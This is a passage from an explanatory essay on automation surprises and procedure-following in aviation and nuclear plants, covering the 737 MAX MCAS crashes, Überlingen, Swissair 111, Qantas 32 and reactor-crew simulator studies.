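The next generation of the aircraft, the 737 MAX, also had a system that could act on one faulty sensor. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software meant to make the MAX feel to pilots like the older 737NG. It was active when they flew by hand with the flaps up. If a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

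Pilots normally trim the aircraft by moving the stabilizer themselves, so that they do not have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column. They use thumb switches that run an electric motor, or a wheel beside the seat that moves the stabilizer through cables. MCAS used the motor and could tilt the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. It stopped if a pilot countered it with the thumb switches, but started again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, and MCAS used only one at a time.

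Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manual. It expected that if MCAS moved the stabilizer by mistake, pilots would recognise a familiar problem called runaway trim and respond quickly. A US House committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. In a 2012 Boeing simulator test, one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic.

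The tests also left out much of what a real crew would face. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the unwanted stabilizer movement but not the faulty sensor behind it, which would also set off a stall warning and several other alerts. The assumed response time therefore came from pilots handling one problem, while the crews in both accidents had several.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, describes the flight from the pilots' point of view. The left sensor gave wrong readings from the start. The captain's stall warning went off as he lifted the nose for takeoff and continued throughout the flight. Within seconds, the crew also received alerts that the left and right instruments showed different altitudes and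 airspeeds.

The captain called for the unreliable airspeed checklist, but the first officer had trouble finding it, and there is no evidence that they finished it. They retracted the flaps, as crews normally do after takeoff, and could not have known that this armed MCAS. The captain countered MCAS 21 times with his thumb switch, without mentioning it aloud, before he handed over the controls. The first officer trimmed too little, and the aircraft dived.

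Another crew had flown the same aircraft the night before, with the same fault and an extra pilot in the cockpit. They switched off the electric trim, used the hand wheel instead and landed safely. So a crew could recover without knowing about MCAS. But those pilots didn't mention the stall warning in their notes for the mechanics, or say that they had switched off the electric trim.

### Why the Ethiopian crew could not trim by hand

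After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to treat the problem as runaway trim. Crews were to disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, then control the aircraft with the column and the electric trim. If the stabilizer kept moving, they were to use two cut-out switches to disconnect the trim motor, then turn the trim wheel by hand.

On 10 March 2019 the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after takeoff from Addis Ababa. MCAS pushed the nose down twice. The captain partly reversed the movement with his thumb switch, then agreed when the first officer suggested using the cut-out switches. The stabilizer did not move when MCAS commanded it a third time.

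But the aircraft was still badly out of trim. When a pilot pulls back to hold up a nose-heavy aircraft, the air presses harder on the stabilizer, and the force grows with speed. A pilot turning the hand wheel has to overcome that force through cables and a screw. The engines were still near takeoff power, and the aircraft was passing its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. The first officer tried the wheel and reported that it was not working. The cut-out procedure depended on a pilot being able to turn the wheel, which is possible at moderate speeds or when the stabilizer is not far out of position.

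On the 737 MAX, either cut-out switch disabled both the automatic trim and the thumb switches that pilots used to trim the aircraft themselves. The 737NG had let pilots cut off the automatic trim and keep their thumb switches.

About two and a half minutes later, the crew apparently turned the electric trim back on. They used the thumb switches twice, very briefly. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground. All 157 people aboard died.

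This is also only a partial case of a crew following procedure. Boeing's bulletin had mentioned that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column before cutting the trim off, and these pilots only partly did so. They also left the autothrottle on. They then went against the procedure by restoring the electric trim, probably because they saw no other way to raise the nose.

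Investigators still disagree about how much this mattered. Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, attributed the accident to repeated nose-down commands that MCAS made because of a faulty sensor. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause, but said the crew could have recovered with the procedures they had. The BEA, the French investigation agency, thought the report neglected the crew's part. The BEA said that the crew did not follow the procedures for a stall warning and unreliable airspeed just after takeoff, that the captain insisted on engaging the autopilot, and that the crew used the electric trim too little and did not reduce power as the speed rose. The NTSB also thought the sensor failed because something, most likely a bird, had struck it, while the Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault.

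The American and French objections are strong where they concern the crew's actions. Less power would have made the wheel easier to turn, and more electric trim would have left less to correct with the wheel. But the objections show only that recovery was possible. Boeing's safety case depended on recovery being very likely, in a noisy cockpit, for any crew whose sensor failed. Two of the three crews known to have faced the problem did not recover.

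### Überlingen: two instructions for one aircraft

In the collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, the automation worked. The person who lacked information was the air traffic controller.

Large airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system, or TCAS. When two aircraft get too close, their systems exchange signals and choose opposite manoeuvres, and a recorded voice tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The advice is safe only if neither crew does the reverse.

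Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. The Tupolev carried 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, and the Boeing carried two pilots. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict alert on his radar. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone Zurich but could not get through.

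The Zurich controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, as they started down, they received a TCAS advisory to climb. The DHL crew received an advisory to descend and followed it. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the advisory to climb, but another answered that the controller was sending them down. The controller, who could not see either advisory, then repeated his instruction. He was busy with another aircraft when the DHL crew reported their TCAS descent, 13 seconds before the collision that killed all 71 people on the two planes.

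The German investigators found that the Tupolev crew had acted against the advice of their TCAS, and that the rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The airline's manual called air traffic control instructions and looking outside the most important protection against collisions, and described TCAS as an additional aid. Another passage prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice, so the crew would have broken one part of the manual whatever they did. They followed an approved rule, but it depended on the controller knowing what the other aircraft was about to do.

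Two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people aboard had already nearly collided in January 2001, after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. Japanese investigators called for clearer international rules in July 2002, the month of the Überlingen accident.

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures to require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller's instruction conflicts with it. Once a crew reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Engineers also changed the software. The earlier version could reverse its advice if one crew did not comply, but not when the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height, as these two had. Version 7.1 can reverse its advice in that situation too.

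The new rule removes the ambiguity without giving the controller any more information. A great advantage is that nobody has to work out in the last half minute whose information is better. But the rule relies on the crew telling the controller what they are doing, and at Überlingen that message came when he was not listening.

### How often automation surprises crews

Automation surprises are common and very rarely end like this. The best estimate for ordinary flying comes from *Automation surprise* (De Boer and Hurts, 2017), a questionnaire study of 200 Dutch airline pilots. It estimates that each pilot has about three surprises a year, or roughly one in every 110 flights, based on the sample's median of 28 flights a month. Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state.

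De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same questionnaire to compare two explanations. The first is complacency, meaning that pilots trust the automation too much and stop checking it. The second is that pilots are always fitting what they see to what they expect, and are surprised when the two no longer match. In the questionnaire, pilots recalled the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" and reported who had discovered the surprise, what had caused it, and whether they trusted the system less afterwards.

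Of the pilots who answered, 89% had discovered the surprise themselves, 7% had learned of it from an alert and 5% from a colleague. Fifty-nine percent said their trust had not changed. They most often blamed a system malfunction (63% of cases), followed by a wrong manual input (24%) and a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems (19%). De Boer and Dekker conclude that the second explanation fits better and that better design would help more than trying to correct individual pilots.

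The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The two researchers treat most of the reported malfunctions as misunderstandings, on the grounds that aircraft systems seldom break, but they did not check any of the events. They also report excessive trust as a cause in only 12% of cases, but that figure is 38 mentions out of all 315 reasons the pilots ticked. As a share of the 180 surprises, the base they used for the 63%, it is 21%. That would put excessive trust slightly ahead of lack of knowledge, at 19%, if both figures use the same base. Pilots may also not recall their own complacency, or a surprise that somebody else had to point out.

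No surprise in the Dutch survey came to light through a controller, but controllers did notice some of those in reports that pilots filed soon after the event. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, found 234 surprises in a US database of confidential safety reports from 2012. Air traffic control noticed the problem before the pilots or at the same time in 20% of them. Where the aircraft had strayed off course, controllers noticed first in 63%. The US figures may be too high, because filing a report can protect pilots from a penalty, which gives them more reason to file when a controller has noticed the problem.

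In 64% of the American cases, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. More than half of the surprises came during arrival and approach. Of the events with a known trigger, about two-thirds began with pilots' errors in using the automation, but in half of those the pilots were trying to carry out an instruction from air traffic control.

Surprises are more prominent in accidents. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), which the FAA published, draws on 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, 734 pilot reports and observers' records of 9,155 ordinary flights. Pilots had selected a wrong mode in 27% of the accidents (about seven). The working group chose accidents that involved managing the flight path, so the share among all accidents is presumably lower.

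Many airlines require pilots to call out and cross-check every mode change. The observers' notes showed that crews could do this correctly and still become confused about the mode in ways that affected the flight path. The crews who avoided confusion went beyond the procedures by working out in advance what a mode would do and talking it through. Several airlines told the group that they had stressed callouts so heavily that pilots paid too little attention to where the aircraft was going.

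### Finding the mismatch before a crew does

Designers can look for some of these automation surprises with formal methods, which means describing a system mathematically and checking every sequence of events the description allows. They write one model of how the machine behaves and another of how its operator thinks it behaves, then run both on the same events and look for any point where the results differ.

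A car's cruise control is simple enough to check by hand. Andre and Degani analysed an incident in which Degani was driving. He had set the cruise control to 40 mph in slow traffic, then pressed the accelerator and driven at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten the setting. He took his foot off the pedal to let the car glide down the exit ramp, and just below 40 mph the engine surged. He lost control of the car as it sped into the intersection, which was empty.

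A slightly simplified version of the machine has four modes once the driver has switched it on:

- Standby: no speed is set, and the driver controls the speed.
- Active: the machine holds the set speed.
- Override: the driver is pressing the accelerator to go faster than the set speed.
- Cancelled: the driver has braked, and the machine does nothing until told to resume.

Suppose the driver's picture has only two modes, "I control the speed" and "the machine controls the speed", and that he thinks pressing either pedal puts him in control for good. The incident then looks like this:

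| Event | Machine's mode | Driver's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Switches on | Standby | I control the speed |
| Presses "set" at 40 mph | Active | The machine controls the speed |
| Accelerates to 60 mph | Override | I control the speed |
| Lifts foot; car slows to 40 mph | Active | I control the speed |

In the last row of the table, the machine has taken over and the driver does not know it. Four modes and two beliefs make eight possible combinations. Trying every pedal and button, starting from standby, leads to five of them: the four in the table, and "cancelled" with the driver in control. Four of these five are harmless for as long as they last. The check has found that the harmful one, in the last row, can be reached.

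The check also identifies the step that leads to the mismatch. The driver causes every other mode change by pressing something, but the change from override to active happens by itself when the speed drops to 40. The controls look the same in override as in standby, so even a driver who understood the machine perfectly could not tell from them what would happen when he lifted his foot. A light that stays on whenever a set speed is in force would distinguish the two modes. The designer could then add a third mode to the driver's model, "the machine is waiting to take over", and run the check again to confirm that no mismatch remains.

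Computers can do this for much larger systems. In 2002 John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, modelled part of the MD-88 airliner's autopilot and a plausible version of what pilots believed about it. His program found a sequence of events in which the autopilot would fly through the altitude the crew had selected. Researchers had already seen this surprise crews in a simulator.

Barshi and colleagues applied the idea to the MAX. If the autopilot wrongly trims the nose down, a pilot who pulls back on the column operates a switch under the floor that stops the trim motor. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing made it bypass that switch. Pulling back therefore stopped the autopilot's trim but not MCAS's, and the pilot had no way to tell which system was moving the stabilizer. A designer who drew this model before the aircraft flew could have seen the conflict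 and added a clear indication, an alert or training.

Barshi and colleagues did their analysis after the accidents, when they knew where to look. Someone doing it in advance has to guess what operators believe, and pilots do not all believe the same thing. The model must also include the right faults. If a model of the Turkish aircraft had assumed two working altimeters, a check of the autothrottle would have found nothing wrong, because the autothrottle would have entered retard flare only just above the runway.

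### Better monitoring or better design

After the Amsterdam crash, Boeing advised crews to watch their instruments more closely and intervene earlier. Dekker objected that this amounted to telling pilots to mistrust the machine and "stare harder at it", and that a single faulty altimeter could still cause the same accident. People are bad at noticing when something fails to happen, especially when the system has just done what they wanted.

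The case for monitoring is that it can catch faults nobody has thought of. The Turkish pilots' displays showed the correct airspeed throughout, and a glance at it would have revealed the danger whatever the cause. The working group found that pilots regularly deal with equipment problems, which came up on 20% of the ordinary flights that observers recorded. Woods and Sarter favour better design, but they also credit pilots' skill with preventing most surprises from becoming accidents. Pilots and training managers told them about the tricks and cautions that crews share to work around awkward systems.

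The expectation that pilots will catch a known fault cannot justify leaving it in place. In the Turkish and MAX cases, Boeing had considered the failure beforehand and counted on pilots to catch it, but it tested that prediction under easier conditions than the MAX crews faced. A design change does not need such a prediction. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too steep, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column.

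Design changes also have limits. The Dutch Safety Board tested the software that compares the two altimeters and found that it did not always prevent retard flare. Comparison also does not help if both sensors fail in the same way. The board therefore recommended both design changes and training, including more reliable altimeters, an audible low-speed warning if tests showed that it worked, and regular practice in recovering from a stall.

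The working group recommended better training and crew procedures in the near term, because airlines keep aircraft for decades, and fewer, simpler modes with better feedback in the longer term. Trippe and Mauro would also have air traffic control make fewer unnecessary late changes, since these set off so many of the errors. Pilots can learn what each mode controls and where it gets its data, but only if the manufacturer tells them. The Turkish crew could not have learned from their manuals which altimeter the autothrottle used, and it is uncertain how much they would have benefited from training for surprise.

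## Whether crews notice that a procedure no longer fits

Most of the crews described so far found out too late, or never, that a procedure rested on a false assumption. Accident reports cannot show how typical these crews were, because investigators rarely write up a crew that noticed the problem in time and landed normally. Researchers have therefore put pilots and reactor operators into simulators and given them emergencies that the procedures did not quite fit. Most crews coped, but crews did much worse when the mismatch was hard to see.

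### Two models and a double bind

Dekker describes two models of how procedures make work safe. In the rule-following model, a procedure is the best-thought-out way to do a job, and therefore the safest. Following it mostly means applying simple if-then rules, such as running a particular checklist when a particular light comes on. Safety comes from people following procedures, so an organisation improves safety by teaching the procedures better and checking that people comply.

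In the skill model, a procedure is one resource among several. It cannot cover every circumstance, and somebody has to decide when it applies. Safety comes from people being good at judging when and how to adapt it. An organisation improves safety by finding out why practice differs from the written procedures and by helping people develop that judgement. Dekker's example is the checklist before landing. Engineers could automate nearly all of its items, such as lowering the landing gear, but as of 2003 nobody had fully done so. Approaches differ in timing and workload, and pilots have to fit the items to each one.

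Dekker prefers the skill model, partly because following rules has sometimes killed people. He cites the 1949 Mann Gulch wildfire in the United States, where, by his account, the firefighters who died were the ones who obeyed the rule to carry their tools everywhere.

But he does not think people can adapt procedures whenever they like. A crew may keep to a procedure despite signs that it no longer fits, or adapt it without knowing enough about the situation, and they have to choose before they know which choice would be a mistake. The idea that this puts crews in a double bind, where they risk blame whether they follow a procedure or depart from it, comes from a 2000 paper by David Woods and Lawrence Shattuck.

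In Dekker's view, stricter enforcement does not help crews notice that a procedure no longer fits. A pilot who expects punishment for departing from a checklist will wait for stronger evidence that the checklist is wrong. Collecting that evidence takes time the crew may not have.

### Swissair 111: could a quicker decision have saved the aircraft?

Dekker's main example is Swissair flight 111, an MD-11 that left New York for Geneva on 2 September 1998. The pilots smelled something odd, then saw smoke, and diverted to Halifax. Drawing on a 1999 Wall Street Journal article, Dekker presents the two pilots as examples of his two models. The first officer suggested descending fast and dumping fuel early. The captain told him not to descend too quickly, put off deciding about the fuel and insisted on going through the smoke checklists. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 229 people aboard.

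The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003*, published in 2003 after Dekker had finished his paper, makes this a weaker example than it seemed. The board found that the fire most likely began when an electrical arc lit the covering of some insulation blankets above the cockpit ceiling, where there were no smoke detectors. The pilots took the smoke for an air conditioning problem, which is not usually urgent, and the board thought other crews would probably have done the same.

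| Minutes after the first smell | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:37 | Crew reports smoke and asks to divert |
| 4:58 | Crew heads for Halifax and starts to descend |
| 13:07 | Captain switches off cabin power |
| 13:31 | Autopilot disconnects; other systems begin to fail |
| 14:04 | Crew declares an emergency |
| 15:03 | Flight recorders stop |
| About 16:20 | Earliest possible landing, as the board calculated it |
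| 20:40 | Aircraft hits the sea |

The board's calculation assumed that the crew began an emergency descent at the best possible moment, 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the first smell, and that the fire damaged nothing. Deciding sooner would have given the pilots more time to find their charts and prepare the cabin, but it would not have got them to Halifax much sooner, because the aircraft was already flying roughly towards it at more than eight nautical miles a minute. Even with the ideal descent, the pilots would have been losing their instruments in thick smoke by the time they landed. The fire also disabled the wing slats and may have disabled some of the braking systems, in which case the aircraft could not have stopped on the runway.

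H. G. Bombardi, an airline captain, disagreed in AeroSafety World (2009). He flew the diversion in an MD-11 simulator, starting where the crew had turned for Halifax, and took between 9 minutes 19 seconds and 10 minutes 15 seconds to land. On the real flight, the landing would have come 14 to 15 minutes after the first smell, when systems were already failing. His simulator had no smoke and no failures, and at times he exceeded the aircraft's speed limits. He acknowledged that nobody can know how the fire would have affected a real crew. He argued for fire sensors in hidden spaces, and thought the pilots had done nothing wrong given the information they had.

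One step that the captain carried out correctly may have made things worse. The checklist for smoke of unknown origin began with switching off power to the cabin, which also stopped the fans that drew air towards the back of the aircraft. The airflow above the ceiling reversed and carried hot gases towards the cockpit, and the autopilot disconnected 24 seconds later. The fire was already growing quickly by then, so the step may only have hastened failures that would have happened anyway. The checklist also wrongly assumed that this step would cut the power to cabin equipment. Contractors had wired the new passenger entertainment system to a different supply, so it would have stayed on. The board found no link between that flaw and the start or spread of the fire.

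The whole emergency lasted less than 21 minutes, but the complete checklist could take 20 to 30 minutes, and preparing to land came at the end of it.

Swissair 111 is a partial case of an accident that happened while a procedure was followed. The checklist assumed more time than the crew had, but the fire would very probably have destroyed the aircraft whatever they did, so the accident is poor evidence that pilots should depart from checklists more readily. One of the board's criticisms instead supports adding a procedure, since it found that the crew had none for locating the source of smoke while preparing to land quickly. The captain is also a poor example of a pilot who follows rules by rote. He taught the smoke checklist in the simulator and made his students explain what each position of an important switch would do before they turned it.

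### Qantas 32: declining part of a procedure

On 4 November 2010 an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst at about 7,000 feet, soon after take-off from Singapore. Debris hit the left wing and the fuselage. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA* (2013) describes significant damage to the electrical, hydraulic and other systems.

The A380 has a monitoring system called ECAM that detects faults and displays a procedure for each. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's "professional" response* lists some of what ECAM showed the crew: two failed electrical systems, wing slats that did not work, reduced flight controls, and multiple messages about the brakes and fuel. The crew considered returning at once, but decided to hold at their current altitude while they worked through the messages, which took about 50 minutes.

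Meanwhile the second officer went into the cabin to look at the wing and saw a trail of fuel about half a metre wide streaming from beneath it, according to a Flight Safety Foundation account. Several of the displayed procedures called for moving fuel between tanks, the normal remedy when one side holds more than the other. That remedy depends on the tanks and pipes being intact. The pilots doubted that they were, so they accepted the imbalance instead of moving fuel. They landed safely with 469 people aboard.

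This is a good example of adapting a procedure, but the crew had advantages that the Swissair pilots lacked. Five pilots were in the cockpit, including two check captains who were there to assess others. The aircraft was still controllable, so they could wait. They could also test the doubtful assumption by looking out of a window. The crew carried out most of the steps on the displays and declined only those they had a specific reason to distrust.

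It is harder to know how the pilots reached those decisions. On his website, QF32 (2013), Captain Richard de Crespigny praises the official report for detailing what the pilots did, but complains that it does not explain why, and refers readers to his book. The safe landing also does not prove that moving the fuel would have caused an accident.

### Thirty-eight emergencies in a simulator

The most detailed evidence on how crews handle a procedure that doesn't fit the situation comes from *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994), a study for the NRC. It examined whether reactor operators still needed to understand an emergency when they had detailed procedures to follow. By then, American plants had replaced their event-based procedures with largely symptom-based ones.

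Up to 11 crews from each of two plants took part. They included both operators currently on shift and other qualified staff. The researchers designed two difficult emergencies and ran a different version of each at each plant. They filmed the crews, transcribed parts of what they said, and looked for moments when the operators did something that was not a step in the procedure. They analysed 38 runs.

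#### A procedure the crews could not reach

In one simulated emergency, reactor water leaked into a low-pressure cooling system outside the containment building. The plant had a procedure for this kind of leak, but operators could reach it only from one step in the general leak procedure, and only if there was radiation in a neighbouring building when they got to that step. The researchers timed the scenario so that the radiation would appear after that.

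Nine crews faced this version. Six reached the step before the radiation appeared, and two moved to another procedure before reaching that step. Only the remaining crew qualified for the right procedure. The rules for using the procedures gave the other eight no way to go back when the radiation appeared.

All nine crews eventually worked out that something was wrong with the low-pressure system. Five realised early that this was no ordinary leak, because the reactor was losing water quickly but the containment was not becoming as humid or radioactive as it should have been. Three crews opened the special procedure on their own judgement. Seven decided to isolate the leaking part of the system, five of them because of their own diagnosis. Most crews also kept working through the ordinary procedures, since they still had to cool the reactor.

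The crews had more trouble with a second leak, from the low-pressure system into another set of cooling pipes, because the emergency procedures did not cover that kind of leak. By the end, five crews had correctly identified the source, though an instructor had told one of them what it was. Poor communication also made the problem harder to diagnose. One shift supervisor noticed that a tank had burst, an important clue, but never told the rest of his crew.

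#### A step that would have undone the recovery

In the other emergency, the steam generators lost their water supply, so they could no longer remove heat from the reactor. At one plant, the crews could restore the flow by opening some valves and using a different set of pumps. They were then directed back to the procedure they had been using when the water supply failed. One of its steps was to close those valves, which would have cut off the water again.

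Eight crews reached that step, and all eight left the valves open. One supervisor explained, "We opened them intentionally, I am not going to close them again." The mismatch was easy to spot because the operators had opened the valves themselves shortly before. The procedure writers had also anticipated it, and a background document said operators would need to use their judgement. Even so, the researchers had heard of a crew that followed the step in a training exercise and lost the water.

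The next decision, whether to start emergency injection, was much harder. Crews were supposed to inject if the pressure in the pressurizer was below 1,830 pounds per square inch. Seven crews reached this step with the pressure too low, and all seven decided not to inject. They reasoned that their own actions had cooled the reactor water and made it shrink, which lowers the pressure even without a leak. They also had a good reason to avoid injecting unnecessarily, because they could lose the water supply they had just restored.

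Five of the seven were right. In the other two runs a relief valve was leaking, and the reactor needed the injection. One of those crews recognised the problem later and started the injection. The other had not found the leak when the simulation ended, but four of its five members were helping with the experiment, so only one person was really being tested.

Both simple policies would have failed here. If every crew had obeyed the step, two would have been right and five would have injected unnecessarily. The crews did better by using their judgement, but the two errors were potentially serious. The control room readings looked much the same either way.

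One transcript shows a crew in this double bind. The pressurizer gauges read almost zero, and a standing rule required injection when the level was below 4%. The technical adviser argued that the crew's own cooling had caused the drop. The supervisor agreed with him but said, "I don't want to get in trouble here". They decided to watch the level and inject if it would not hold. About three minutes later, it had risen back to 6%.

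Crews could also be too reluctant to use their judgement. In the version at the other plant, the water supply never came back, and a caution in the procedure allowed crews to start injection early if conditions were getting worse. Most did not realise they had this choice and let conditions deteriorate to a limit where the procedure gave an explicit instruction.

In every scenario, at least one of the roughly ten crews (about 10%) had difficulty finding the problem and dealing with it. That figure is only a rough guide to real emergencies, because so few crews took part, the researchers chose situations that demanded judgement, and operators in a simulator expect trouble.

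### When the symptoms are hidden

A later experiment at the Halden Reactor Project's simulator in Norway compared an easy and a hard version of the same accident. Fourteen crews dealt with a burst steam generator tube, the accident that happened at Ginna. Operators normally use radiation alarms on the steam side to identify which steam generator is leaking. In the hard version, a steam pipe broke just before the tube burst, and the automatic response to that break kept those alarms from going off.

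In the easy version, 13 of the 14 crews identified and isolated the correct steam generator within the researchers' 20-minute limit. In the hard version, only seven did so, even with 25 minutes. The other seven took longer, and delay can let the steam generator overfill, as it did at Ginna.

At the end of the hard version, the researchers also made a relief valve on the pressurizer fail to close completely after the crew had used it. Seven crews had an indicator that correctly showed the valve open, and all of them ordered the backup valve closed within five minutes. The other seven had an indicator that wrongly showed it shut, and none of them did. Something close to this had happened at Three Mile Island. The crews knew about that accident, but knowing that an indicator can be wrong did not help these seven recognise within five minutes that theirs was.

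### Familiar emergencies and unfamiliar ones

Pilots show a similar gap. In *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2005) report on 107 emergencies and abnormal events described to a confidential US reporting system. They called an event "textbook" if it usually involved a single failure, crews practised it often, and a good checklist existed.

| | Handled well | Not handled well |
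|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 19 | 3 |
| Non-textbook | 6 | 79 |

People handled 86% of the textbook events well and only 7% of the others. The true difference is probably smaller. Reporting is voluntary, and Burian and colleagues point out that pilots mostly file reports when something has gone badly. The "not handled well" category also includes events in which the crew did their part but the checklist was poor or someone else made a mistake.

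Some of the reports describe failures that happened while crews followed a procedure correctly. One crew, still on the ground, responded to smoke with steps written for smoke in flight, which included switching off the recirculation fans. On the ground, one of those fans was the main source of cooling for the electronic equipment, which then overheated.

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams avoided the problem of voluntary reporting by testing 18 airline pilots directly. They used three emergencies that all the pilots had to practise regularly: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced every emergency in the form familiar from training, and again when they weren't expecting it. The pilots responded correctly and in much the same way to the familiar versions, but their responses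 to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied widely. They knew the procedures but had little practice in recognising when to use them.

Ordinary training does little to correct this. Burian and colleagues explain that simulator time is expensive, so instructors present one fault after another and often reset the simulator before the crew has finished dealing with the current fault. Pilots rarely if ever face a simulated fault that has no checklist. The checklists also nearly always work, so the warning light goes out, the valve opens, or the engine fire stops. Pilots therefore get almost no experience of following a procedure correctly and finding that it hasn't worked.

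Warnings are less reliable in actual operation than in training. One study found that between 1994 and 1999, there were 200 false smoke alarms in aircraft cargo holds for every real one. A crew that doubts an alarm will usually be right, which makes it harder to recognize a real one.

### The case for following the procedure anyway

The procedure is usually right, and people can depart from it for bad reasons, so none of this means that crews should trust their own judgement over the checklist.

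In August 2001 the crew of an Air Transat Airbus A330 over the Atlantic noticed that one side of the aircraft held less fuel than the other. Working from memory, they opened a valve that let the fuller side supply both engines. The written checklist warned against doing this if there might be a leak. There was a leak, and opening the valve fed more fuel into it. Both engines stopped, but the pilots glided to the Azores and all 306 people aboard survived.

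Twenty years later, a Qantas crew made the opposite mistake. According to the ATSB's *Diversion due to fuel imbalance and engine shutdown emphasises importance of checklist* (2024), somebody had left the same kind of valve open on a Boeing 737 after moving fuel before the flight. The pilots got an imbalance warning just after reaching cruising altitude between Perth and Adelaide. They suspected a leak and felt short of time because they were about to fly over water. According to the ATSB's investigation summary, they shortened the checklists and accidentally did one step out of order. This invalidated their test for a leak, which appeared to confirm one, so they shut down a healthy engine.

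The consequences can be much worse when people do not know what a rule is protecting them from. In September 1999, workers at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, mixed a uranium solution in buckets and poured it into a tank that was the wrong shape to hold so much safely. A chain reaction started, and two of the workers died. Their shortcut went further than the one the company had already written into its unapproved manual.

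Emergencies also impair the judgement crews need to adapt a procedure. Burian and colleagues explain that stress narrows people's attention to whatever seems most threatening and reduces how much information they can hold in mind. It affects practised physical skills, such as handling the controls, much less. The pilot and researcher Michael Gillen said in a talk reported by the Flight Safety Foundation that a strong startle may impair thinking for up to 30 seconds. Someone who had weeks to write a checklist in an office may well have thought more clearly than a pilot can in those 30 seconds.

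Dekker himself gives another reason for sticking to procedures. Organisations often write rules for the worst case, so on an ordinary day people can take a shortcut without harm. Each success makes the shortcut seem normal, and the next one goes only a little further. Nobody involved feels they are breaking a rule, because everyone around them works the same way.

Supporters of the skill model reply that departures from procedure are a normal part of safe work. *Towards a Worker-Centered Framework for Categorizing Procedural Adaptations* (Ashraf, Peres and Sasangohar, 2026) provides some evidence for this from outside accident reports. Fourteen operators at a petrochemical company wore cameras on their hard hats while loading chemicals into railway cars and trucks, and three researchers compared the video with the written procedures step by step. The operators completed every task, although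 32.9% of the 1,422 steps differed from the written procedures. About 15% of the steps were out of order, 10% used a different method, and 8% left out or added something.

The researchers interviewed workers at the plant and found that some departures from procedure were extra safety checks, while others saved time or were how everyone did the job. A count of departures is therefore a poor measure of risk unless it separates these kinds. The study does support Dekker's objection to the Boeing figures on pilot deviation, since a third of steps can depart from procedure on days when nothing goes wrong.

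But it cannot show that the departures were safe. The video covered only 40 procedures. Forty successes in a row would not be surprising even if one in 20 went wrong, and a chemical plant needs a failure rate far below that. The operators also knew they were on camera.

### Planning to adapt

The two models can be combined, although their supporters disagree. A crew that knows a procedure well also knows what should happen next, which helps them notice when it doesn't. Five of the nine crews in the 1994 study used this knowledge to realise early that their leak was unusual.

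Dekker proposes that organisations teach people how to adapt procedures, with the limits understood in advance, so that they do not have to improvise in an emergency. For example, Örjan Goteman noticed that airline pilots drop some tasks when they are overloaded. He suggested that an airline should decide beforehand which tasks pilots can drop first and train them accordingly, so that they would still depart from the full procedure, but in a planned way.

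The transcripts in Roth and colleagues suggest what such training might include. Before deciding against injection, two of the crews looked for a cause for the low readings, checked other instruments for signs of a leak, considered what harm the injection might do, and made sure that the senior people agreed. One crew also chose a condition under which it would change its decision. These sensible habits all take less than a few minutes. They do not guarantee the right answer, because another crew also talked it over and wrongly agreed that there was no leak.

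Experiments on training for surprise have had modestly encouraging results. Annemarie Landman and her colleagues first found that airline pilots had more difficulty recovering from a simulated stall when it surprised them. She told PsyPost (2018) that skills people practise only in predictable scenarios are "brittle", but cautioned that it was still unclear how best to train for surprise.

Her group then tried varying the training, in a study PsyPost also reported. Twenty airline pilots practised manoeuvres in an unfamiliar simulated aircraft. Some practised in a predictable way, while the others faced varied problems that were hard to anticipate. The pilots from the unpredictable training made better use of throttle and airspeed when they later faced a surprise. The two groups did about equally well on the routine tests.

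The sample was small, at twenty pilots, and the test measured how they handled an aircraft, which is a different skill from deciding whether to believe a checklist. A fair test of that decision would have to include both right and wrong procedures, since training that makes pilots quicker to abandon a bad checklist could also make them quicker to abandon a good one.

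## Why standard reliability estimates miss these accidents

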